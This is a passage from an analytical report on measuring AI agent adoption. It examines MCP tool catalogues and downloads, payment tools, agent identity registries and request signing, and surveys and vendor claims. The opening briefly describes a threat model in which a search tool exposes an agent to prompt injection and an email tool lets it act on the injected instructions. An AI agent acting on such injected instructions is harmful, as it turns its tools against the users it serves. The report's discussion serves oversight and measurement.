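Danger often comes from a combination of tools. For example, a search tool can expose an agent to prompt injection, and an email tool can let it act on the injected instructions. Counts of published tools don't show which ones people connect to the same agent.

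### How Stein collected and labelled 177,436 tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein removed duplicates, projects without a single "star" (a user's bookmark), and servers that did not describe their tools clearly, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine each.

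Claude then labelled each tool with a type of work from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and tasks. To check the labels, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 servers or tools without seeing Claude's answers.

| Label | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Area of work, for servers | 78% | 0.32 |
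| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Type of payment tool | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for area of work is low because most servers concern software, so someone who answered "software" every time would have matched Claude on about two thirds of them. The labels for action tools are much better supported than those for general-purpose tools, which only six people checked.

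To estimate use, Stein took monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data. The libraries count packages, not tools, so Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server:

Action share = sum of (installations × action tools) / sum of (installations × all tools)

Counting every tool in each installation gives servers with many tools more weight. Suppose 1,000 people install a browser server with 20 action tools and five perception tools, and 10,000 people install a search server with a single perception tool. Action tools then make up 20,000 of the 35,000 tools counted, or 57%, although only one installation in eleven includes any.

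### The shift towards action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control browsers and computers accounted for most of the increase. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools.

The starting figure is unreliable because Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, so the first month covers less than a week of use. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. A delete tool added in a server's sixth month would therefore count as present from the start.

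Such changes are common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, 40.6% had done so silently, and 4.2% had redirected users to a different host while keeping the same registered identity. A label from February may therefore describe a tool that no longer exists. Even so, these problems do not easily explain a rise as large as the 38 percentage points Stein reported, and that rise fits the spread of agents that operate browsers.

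Software and IT accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figure probably overstates programming's share of agent activity, because developers are most likely to install packages from npm and PyPI. In Smithery's usage records, which include servers that don't need to be downloaded, the IT share was about 80%. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

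Tang and colleagues put software development at 15% of tools in their much larger collection. This share is lower than Stein's partly because they count infrastructure, data, web and AI tools separately, while Stein groups many of these under IT. They also classify by each tool's operation instead of the occupation it supports. The two percentages therefore don't show that developers moved away from software tools during 2026.

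Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped to write the servers, such as a credit to Claude Code in the project's history or a settings file for a coding agent. Among newly published servers, the share with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. One sign was enough for a server to count, so the 62% includes projects where AI may have done very little. The method also misses many projects that used AI. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged that AI had written the description file in 85 of them, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85.

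The number of public tools grew 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from about 4,900 to 177,000. AI help makes tools easier to publish, so their number is a weaker sign of demand. But monthly downloads grew faster, from 80,000 to 14 million, so the growth wasn't only in unused tools.

### Payment tools and the trial with the Bank of England

Stein rated the stakes of tools with an O\*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted, but stakes explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

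An occupation's rating can misstate how dangerous a tool is. Stein notes that tools for medical occupations process images but don't authorise prescriptions, so their ratings overstate the stakes. A rating can also understate the stakes, since a tool that deletes files would get the medium rating of systems administration even if someone connected it to a hospital's only copy of its records.

Claude sorted payment servers by whether they could show account information, create a payment link, pay through a company such as Stripe, or move money directly. The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In a summary for the institute, Stein highlights a concentration of cryptocurrency tools, whose transactions may be impossible to reverse.

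That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same 13 months, so there is no sign of a particular shift toward finance. The supply of tools also does not track the volume of payments, since x402 settlements on Base fell by about four fifths between November 2025 and January 2026.

The better reason to watch tools is that they appear early. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. A Coinbase wallet server appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official one. But Stein picked these examples knowing how they turned out, and doesn't report how many early tools were not followed by similar releases.

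The payment count was part of a monitoring trial in which the institute worked with UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Stein proposes using tool data as a first scan. If a new kind of payment tool spreads, officials can interview the firms most likely to use it and ask AI companies for usage records. Tool data are cheap, public and easy to collect automatically, but they rarely identify the users. Interviews take months longer, but regulators can ask regulated firms about private systems.

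Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She added that risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Her assessment is compatible with the 34-fold rise, because hobbyists can publish hundreds of wallet tools without any bank using one. But a bank that built a payment agent would probably keep its tools private, so a scan of GitHub would miss the agents most relevant to a bank run.

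### What downloads miss

A download records an installation. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every coding job may install the same server hundreds of times a day, while someone who installs it once and uses it daily for a year adds one download. Stein's figures also leave out cached copies, private mirrors and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude. Stein concludes that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than routine business use.

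Hosted servers widen this gap. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, compared two complete copies of the official registry.

| How users reach the server | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed locally only | 50.4% | 43.6% |
| Hosted remotely only | 42.6% | 49.7% |
| Both | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Not declared | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Nobody has to download a hosted server, because the agent connects to it over the internet. If users switched from a local payment server to a hosted one, downloads would fall even if agents made more payments. Only the hosting company would have a record of every call.

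Downloads are also heavily concentrated in a few servers. In Stein's data, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of npm downloads, and another 13 accounted for 42.9% of PyPI downloads. Stein acknowledges that mislabeling one popular server could noticeably change the results. One large customer could also change them noticeably by reinstalling a browser tool for every job.

### One general tool against a thousand narrow ones

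A tool count can be a poor measure of how much harm an agent could do, because one tool may allow many different actions. Desktop Commander, one of the servers in Stein's collection, lets an agent run any command on a computer, read and write files, and shut down programs. A hypothetical agent with 1,000 tools, each of which looks up a different kind of public record, would score a thousand times higher on a tool count than an agent with only a command line. But the first agent couldn't delete anything, while the second could install more tools for itself and, if its machine stored the password to a company's customer database, copy or erase that database.

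The second agent's limits come from the permissions of the account it uses, which no public registry records. The same command-line tool might be harmless in an isolated test environment.

General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of the tools Stein found but 45.4% of downloads. As these tools spread, a tool's name shows less about what an agent does with it, because an agent can use the same browser tool to open a news story or confirm a bank transfer. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are written workflows for combining tools to do a particular job. A skill for filing tax returns would show more about how agents are used than another browser download. But Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

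### How many servers existed by late 2026

The project that maintains the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard launched a preview of its official registry in September 2025, calling it a "single source of truth" for servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A year later, estimates of the number of servers still differed more than fivefold. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub for projects related to MCP and kept those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Tang and colleagues combined data from 17 marketplaces.

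| Count | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stein, verified servers | February 2026 | 19,388 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, all MCP projects on GitHub | June 2026 | 148,919 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, without toy projects | June 2026 | 33,319 |
| Afsar, official registry | 14 July 2026 | 16,548 |
| Kraishan, official registry | August 2026 | 21,643 |
| Afsar, official registry | 22 August 2026 | 24,135 |
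| Tang and colleagues, marketplace listings | Published October 2026 | 368,754 |
| Tang and colleagues, unique servers | Published October 2026 | 124,267 |

Only the official registry's figures form a series, and they show growth of 46% in 39 days. The other rows use different counting rules. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools, 7.5 times as many as Stein, but they searched far more places, didn't require a star, and read the source code instead of the description files. The two totals therefore don't show how much the number of tools grew between February and October.

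Duplicates inflate the larger totals, because each server in the marketplaces appeared in about three listings on average. Many different servers also do the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, and 98.5% of the tools they classified had at least one alternative with the same function. Their 953,172 classified tools covered 58,915 distinct capabilities, or about 16 tools per capability. Another Gmail tool gives agents no new power, but a tool for a new kind of action might, so counting new capabilities would give a better early warning than counting new tools. The count would be approximate, because 13% of the tools in a test sample were in the wrong category.

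Many published servers don't work. Afsar randomly selected 400 npm-installed servers from the official registry and tried to start each one once. Only 195 responded properly. Another 53 needed login details, and 150 failed to start. Some of those failures might have worked on a second attempt, but a raw count of published servers includes them all.

### Counts, downloads and stakes

Half of the tools in Stein's data only read and 36% can act, but the tools that can act account for 65% of downloads. Both figures are far above the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, partly because most actions, such as editing a file, are easy to undo.

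In an invented example, a catalogue contains 60 reading tools, 38 file-editing tools and two payment tools. In the second month, installations of the payment tools triple and nothing else changes.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Installations of reading tools | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Installations of file-editing tools | 11,400 | 11,400 |
| Installations of payment tools | 600 | 1,800 |
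| Action tools, share of catalogue | 40% | 40% |
| Action tools, share of installations | 67% | 69% |
| Payment tools, share of installations | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The raw count doesn't show the change, and the download-weighted share barely shows it. Weighting by stakes is the most informative about risk, provided that the stakes are rated for the tool itself and not for the occupation it supports. As with agents' visits to checkout pages, the number of high-stakes installations is more useful than their share.

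All three measures are easy to manipulate. With AI help, a developer can publish dozens of near-identical servers in a day, or run a script that installs one server thousands of times. Splitting one action tool into five would raise the action share under Stein's formula. A company that wanted to avoid attention could host its tools privately, or replace a clearly named payment tool with a general browser.

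Better labels could come from MCP itself, which lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Companies that host tools could then count calls to destructive ones without reading users' data. In Afsar's sample, however, 58.8% of tools had no such marks, and nearly every server marked either all of its tools or none. Developers also assign the marks themselves, so someone would need to check that a tool marked read-only can't delete anything.

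## Registered and authenticated agent identities

A tool count shows what agents could do, but not who runs them. An agent identity is a record or credential that lets others identify which agent, or whose agent, they are dealing with. Counting identities seems the most direct way to find out how many agents exist. The count bears on N, the number of actions in the formula for uncaught harm, only if most identities belong to working agents, which is probably not the case in the largest public registry studied so far.

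The word "identity" covers three things that people can count.

| What is counted | What one unit shows | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| An entry in a registry | Somebody listed an agent | Anyone, if the registry is public |
| A credential inside a company | The company gave an agent its own login | The company's administrators |
| A signed web request | The sender controlled a particular key | The website, or the network company in front of it |

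An agent may have a credential, sign its requests and be listed in a public registry, or it may do only some of these or none. A manufacturer's purchasing agent, for example, might have a company credential and sign its requests to suppliers' websites but not appear in any public registry.

### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a website check which service sent a request instead of, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts it, taking the sender's word for it. Suppose OpenAI's browsing agent opens a page at an online shoe shop:

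1. OpenAI has already created two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the other, the public key, in a directory on its own domain, so that anyone can check those signatures.
2. The agent's software signs part of the request. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the draft standard, requires the signature to cover the shop's address or the full page address. It must also state when it was made, when it expires and which key made it, and carry the tag "web-bot-auth".
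3. The software adds three headers to the request. According to Kernel's *Web Bot Auth*, they contain the signature, the details of how the software made it, and the location of the key directory.
4. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. The shop decides whether to let the agent in.

The signature covers the shop's address, so someone who copied the request could not reuse it at another site. They might be able to reuse it at the same shop until the signature expired. The signature in a sample request from Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* is valid for an hour. The blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that the standard allows up to 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute.

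Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* lists OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus among the companies that sign requests, and Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai among those that support checking the signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures to help merchants recognise shopping agents. However, Visa counts its AI partners by company, and any of them could run thousands of agents.

### What a signature leaves open

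A valid signature shows that the sender controlled the private key that matches a published public key, but not that the sender means well. The card tester HUMAN Security described could have used an agent that signs its requests. Cloudflare acknowledged the problem in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* in October 2026, and began checking continuously whether verified bots obey sites' crawling rules and slow down when a site signals that they are sending too many requests.

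A signature does not show that the sender is AI. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* gives the example of the company's URL Scanner, which inspects web addresses using a browser service whose requests Cloudflare can recognise by signature. An ordinary script could use such a service in the same way, so a count of signed requests can include requests that no AI agent made.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that agents act for millions of people, but websites see only the intermediary, not the person behind the agent. If one ChatGPT user abuses a shop, the shop may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and blocking every ChatGPT user.

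### The 386,665 identities under EIP-8004

EIP-8004, also called ERC-8004, is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone with a blockchain wallet can register an agent and receive a numbered token. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, but the link can be left blank. A separate registry stores feedback scores for the agent, submitted from other wallets.

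Jin and colleagues studied these registries as part of the "Web4" economy, their term for an internet in which agents hold wallets and trade. On 3 August 2026 they counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains and 527,270 feedback records. Feedback averaged 1.36 records per identity but was concentrated on Base, which had 79% of the feedback and 10.5% of the identities. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, or about one record for every 20 identities.

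Jin and colleagues checked whether registered agents had done anything by looking for transactions from their wallets. They only considered the 20,922 identities (5.4% of the total) that listed an MCP server. They randomly sampled 746 of these from the three blockchains that had the most, and traced them to 605 separate wallets. Of those wallets, 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction since 1 January.

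The 74% figure doesn't cover the other 95% of identities, which list no MCP server and may well be less active. The test for activity was also lenient, since a single transaction in seven months was enough to pass. Where an agent had no wallet, the researchers used its owner's, so a person's own trading could make an agent look active. The sample also under-represents Celo, the blockchain with the most MCP listings, where only 40% of wallets were active. Weighting the three blockchains by their number of listings would lower the overall figure to about 63%.

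In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the registration files of all 173,473 identities registered on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Link to a file still blank | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Identities with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

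Overall, about 12,000 identities, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. Some of those services may not work, and some agents without a valid file may be running, so the 7% is a rough guide to the number of live agents. Few blank entries had a link added after registration, and most of those that did got it within a day.

The earliest entries contained even less information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, of which 2,144 had a link and only 72 yielded a usable description.

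Feedback is a poor sign of activity because one person can open many wallets and praise their own agent from each. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source, which were 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without their feedback, about 6,000 identities, or 3.5% of registrations, would have any. The method may flag too many people, since customers of one exchange could share a funder. But other evidence also suggests that feedback is a poor sign of activity. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain included no proof of a payment or a task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in USDC require.

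The two studies' counts can't be combined to calculate a growth rate. Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' records directly, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry service, which presumably applies different counting rules. Jin and colleagues found fewer identities on Ethereum and Base in August than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, and less than half as much feedback on BNB Smart Chain. The number of identities rose only on BNB Smart Chain, from 90,145 to 238,206, and that blockchain also had the smallest share of MCP listings among the three Jin and colleagues examined in detail.

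### Agent directories inside companies

Companies have more reason to keep accurate lists, because their agents need access to real systems. Microsoft describes the registry in Agent 365 as an inventory of all an organisation's agents, including those made by other companies. An entry in the registry is separate from a credential. Once the registry has found an agent, the customer can give it an Entra Agent ID to control what it can access and monitor what it does.

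The gap between the number of registered agents and the number with their own credentials could be a useful indicator. If a company's registry lists 500 agents and 200 have their own credentials, the other 300 may be using somebody else's login or a shared key. Outsiders can't see either number. Even inside the company, a user needs a special administrator role to see the full list, according to Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026).

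Software changes can also alter the count. Microsoft closed the registry's old view after 1 May 2026, and customers who had registered agents through the old API must register them again through the new one. The agents keep working in the meantime, so if a customer were slow to re-register them, its total would fall even though no agent had stopped.

Many agents never get their own credentials. *Back to the Future*, a post by NIST, the US standards agency, warns that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords. The company's records then attribute the agent's actions to the employee. The post adds that a central list of agents is hard to keep when they run on employees' own computers, under the employees' accounts.

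### The state of the standards

NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing login and permission standards could work for agents. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a shop or bank most needs to identify. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the project was still being planned in November.

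According to NIST's blog post, consumers' agents are harder to identify because a shop has little control over them and they can pass as their users. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives companies design guidance, and Collins (2026), in *Keeping the internet authentic*, reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing a way to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents. Web Bot Auth was still a draft in June. Totals from different systems can't be added together until they use the same definition of one agent. NIST, for example, asks in its concept paper whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. An agent that does 1,000 tasks a day would have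 one identity if identities were fixed, but 1,000 new ones every day if each lasted only for a task.

### How registrations and running agents come apart

One operator can register agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, nearly half the total there, and the largest transaction created 182. Some bulk registrations are genuine and made on behalf of other users. The platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different wallets. But many entries seem to differ only in their number, since 77% of the 98,702 identities with a usable description used one of the same 50 texts.

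Counts of registered identities can understate how many copies of a popular agent are running, because one signing key can cover every copy that a company runs. People who deploy agents to cause harm have good reason to keep them out of the count, since registration would make the agents easier to trace.

In this invented example, all of these things happen at once.

| | Identities, month 1 | Running agents, month 1 | Identities, month 2 | Running agents, month 2 |
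|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk registrations | 400 | 0 | 5,400 | 0 |
| One shopping service | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Small developers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Unregistered agents | 0 | 500 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 501 | 2,600 | 5,501 | 1,940 |

The number of identities rises elevenfold while the number of running agents falls by a quarter. The unregistered share of running agents, which matters most for oversight, grows from 19% to 46%, but this increase can't be detected from the registry.

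### What changes if authentication becomes compulsory

The case for registries is much stronger if websites or payment networks refuse agents that can't authenticate themselves. Blank entries would then stop mattering, because analysts could count only the identities that had authenticated an action in a given month. They could also track the ratio of authenticated to unauthenticated agent activity. A fall in that ratio would be a warning sign that more agents were acting without anyone clearly answerable for them.

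The ratio of authenticated to unauthenticated activity is only as accurate as the estimate of unauthenticated activity. Suppose agents make 10,000 checkout attempts at a shop, of which 6,000 are signed, 2,000 are unsigned but recognisable as agents, and 2,000 pass as people. The shop counts three signed attempts for every unsigned one, but the true ratio is 1.5 to one. If the shop starts refusing unsigned agents and half of the recognisable ones begin to pass as people, the ratio it measures doubles to six to one, while the true ratio stays the same.

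Payment networks could avoid some of this by asking a random sample of cardholders whether an agent made a given purchase. The survey would also count purchases by agents that typed in a card number and passed as people. The sample would have to be large, because if agents make 0.4% of online purchases, the estimate that Mastercard cited, 50,000 sampled purchases would include only about 200 by agents. That is enough to estimate the share of agent purchases that were authenticated to within about seven percentage points, if cardholders remember correctly and answer honestly.

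### Making fake entries expensive

Faking a reputation under EIP-8004 costs almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues found a median cost of $0.0027 per feedback record on Base. At that price, reproducing all 418,959 records that Jin and colleagues counted there would cost about $1,100. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, a limit on any one funder's influence, and a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their feedback.

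Registries could impose similar costs on identities. With a $1 fee, 10,000 fake entries would cost $10,000, and charging the fee every year would clear out abandoned entries. But fees also discourage honest registration. A company that starts 100,000 short-lived agents a day would register one identity for all of them rather than pay $100,000 a day, which would make the count less informative.

A refundable deposit, or stake, costs honest operators less. At $50 per entry, a developer with one real agent would eventually get the $50 back, while 10,000 fake entries would tie up $500,000. The deposit deters fake entries only if somebody looks for them. If inspectors caught one in five, whoever registered them would expect to forfeit $100,000, but if nobody checked, they would lose only the use of the money while it was held.

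Verifying ownership lets registries count owners as well as agents. An operator could still list thousands of agents, but everyone could see that they belonged to one company. A fee alone can't deter bulk listing inside companies. Microsoft, for example, charges $15 a month for each human user of Agent 365, so the number of agents a customer lists doesn't directly affect the charge.

### Privacy and gatekeeping

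Verified ownership means that someone holds a record connecting a person to everything their agent does. One compromise is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for an account without naming its holder. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that this code lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. A shoe shop, for example, could block an abusive customer and keep the rest. The code also lets the shop recognise the same customer on every visit. If every site received the same code for a person, the sites could combine their records and might work out who that person was. Using a different code for each site would largely prevent this, but would also make it harder to trace someone who misused agents across many sites.

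Compulsory authentication would also give power to whoever decides which identities to accept. Anyone can publish a key, but operators must apply to join Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) presents tools that let site owners choose which visitors to admit and charge them for access. Agent Community, a group that favours a decentralised web for agents, considers the protocol sound but objects that in practice a signature becomes one more input to a single company's bot-detection system. A small developer could therefore sign every request correctly and still have its agent blocked.

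Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) announced that applicants can now track their submissions. If Cloudflare also published how many submissions it refused and why, outsiders could judge whether a low authenticated share meant that operators were avoiding identification or had applied and been refused.

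## Company claims, surveys and agent-washing

Many widely quoted figures on agents are companies' own claims, which are harder for outsiders to check than entries in a public registry. Vendors count the agents that customers build with their software, managers answer surveys about their employers, and firms describe their products to investors. These reports are only loosely related to N, the number of actions in the formula for uncaught harm, because a company can count agents that do nothing or call something an agent when it isn't one.

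### How a firm can have 10,000 agents and use 50

Vendors often report how many agents their customers have created. In April 2025, Microsoft told investors that customers had used two of its products to create more than a million custom agents in one quarter. Creating an agent can take minutes. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent builder from the software company HubSpot in which users fill in a template and write no code.

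Suppose a firm with 12,000 employees holds a training day at which most of them build an agent. A year later, its records show the following (all figures are invented).

| What the firm counts | Agents |
|---|---|
| Created since the launch | 10,000 |
| Not yet deleted | 7,500 |
| Used at least once after the training day | 900 |
| Used in the past month | 200 |
| Used on most working days | 50 |

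Every row is true. A vendor has good reason to publish the first, because it is the largest and can never fall. But the last row could mislead too, by understating how much the agents do. If each of those 50 agents processes 2,000 invoices a day, together they handle 100,000.

Some vendors count completed work instead. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, reports "agentic work units", each of which is a task that an agent has completed. This count is closer to N, but the vendor decides what a task is, and correcting a phone number may count as much as issuing a refund.

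Claims about the share of companies that use agents are even vaguer. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, cite Microsoft's statement that 80% of Fortune 500 companies already use agents. If a company needs only one agent to be counted, those 400 companies could have 400 agents in total or four million. The share can also rise by only 20 more percentage points, so it would miss most future growth in agent use.

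### Which surveys ask about agents

The consultancy McKinsey runs one of the few large surveys that ask specifically about agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from 1,719 people who answered in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, respondents came from 97 countries, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of global GDP.

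The survey defined agents as AI systems based on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations was almost unchanged at 22%. Counting pilots and experiments as use raises the figures to 73% for the larger organisations and 59% for the smaller ones.

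Even organisations that are scaling agents use them in only part of the business. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function, and the shares for all 11 functions add up to 84%. Since somewhat under 30% of respondents reported scaling agents anywhere, those organisations were scaling them in about three functions on average.

The US Census Bureau's survey is far larger but covers only AI in general. Every 12 weeks, the Bureau asks each business in a sample of 1.2 million whether it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. An earlier version of the question gave "virtual agents" as an example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a "yes" could have referred to an agent or to dictation software.

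*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and another of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds data from Ramp, a business payments company that can see which of its customers pay for AI. The latest Census figure below comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

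| Source | Whom it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Staff and executives worldwide | Organisations scaling agents | 40% of large, 22% of smaller |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | The same people | Organisations regularly using any AI | 89% |
| Census, in Kent Applied, September–October 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | Any AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
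| Executive survey, in Allen, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by number of employees | Any AI | 78% |
| Worker survey, in Allen, November 2025 | US workers | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries | Any AI | 69% |
| Ramp, in Benaich, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for any AI product | 55.9% |

Only the first row is about agents. The others cover chatbots, and in some cases much older software, so they don't measure agent adoption.

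### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap comes from whether a survey counts firms or their workers. An economy might have 90 firms with ten employees each and ten firms with 1,000 each. If nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, then 17% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of workers. Real employment is also concentrated in large firms. Allen reports that businesses with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7% of large firms used AI by October 2026 on the Census measure.

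The economist John Haltiwanger, who advises the Census Bureau on measuring AI, argues in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that differences in firm size and industry largely explain why the surveys disagree. For large firms in industries such as finance and information, the Census data give adoption rates of 50% to 70%, close to what the executive surveys find.

Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The executive survey in Allen's note is also weighted by employment and gives 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as which firms respond, how the question is worded and who answers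 it.

The wording of a survey question can have a large effect on measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", then switched to "any of its business functions". Measured use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points with the switch, from roughly 5% to 12%. Some factories may have started using AI in the meantime, but most of the rise probably came from the new question. A similar change to the definition of an agent could more than double a reported adoption rate even if actual use stayed the same.

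Survey results also depend on who answers. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In McKinsey's survey, 72% of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI at work were executives or senior managers, who may know their company's plans better than its daily practice. Surveys can also undercount use. About a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, and the working paper found that workers sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it. A manager's answer would miss an agent that an employee had connected to a work account without telling anyone.

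Samples also have biases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same research, reports that only about 10% of businesses responded, though this still yielded around 117,000 responses. Ramp's data record payments, so they don't depend on people's memories, but they cover only Ramp's customers and miss free tools. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless uses Ramp's data to state that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, which is more than twice the Census rate for about the same time.

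Trends within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The same question produced a figure of 24.6% in autumn, so the growth looks real. McKinsey's figure for large organisations rose from 27% to 40%, which is the best survey evidence that agents are spreading. But these figures are a poor guide to how much anyone uses AI. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, yet their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

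### Gartner's estimate of 130 genuine vendors

Agent-washing means presenting ordinary software, chatbots or human labour as autonomous AI agents. The research firm Gartner (2025) popularised the term in *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled by End of 2027*. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling "agentic AI" were genuine, and said the others had mostly relabelled assistants, chatbots and older automation software.

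The 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 such vendors, but only 2.6% of 5,000. Gartner's announcement did not list the 130 or describe a repeatable test, so the estimate is an analyst's judgement. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing software, and they need that advice more if most vendors are not what they claim to be. The estimate dates from June 2025, and many products that only answered questions then may well have gained tools since.

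The AI Agent Index, which publishes its criteria, offers a rough comparison. Staufer and colleagues included 30 of 95 candidate products. The other 65 were not necessarily fake, because the criteria also excluded specialised products and those with few users or small developers.

### The Nate case and other enforcement

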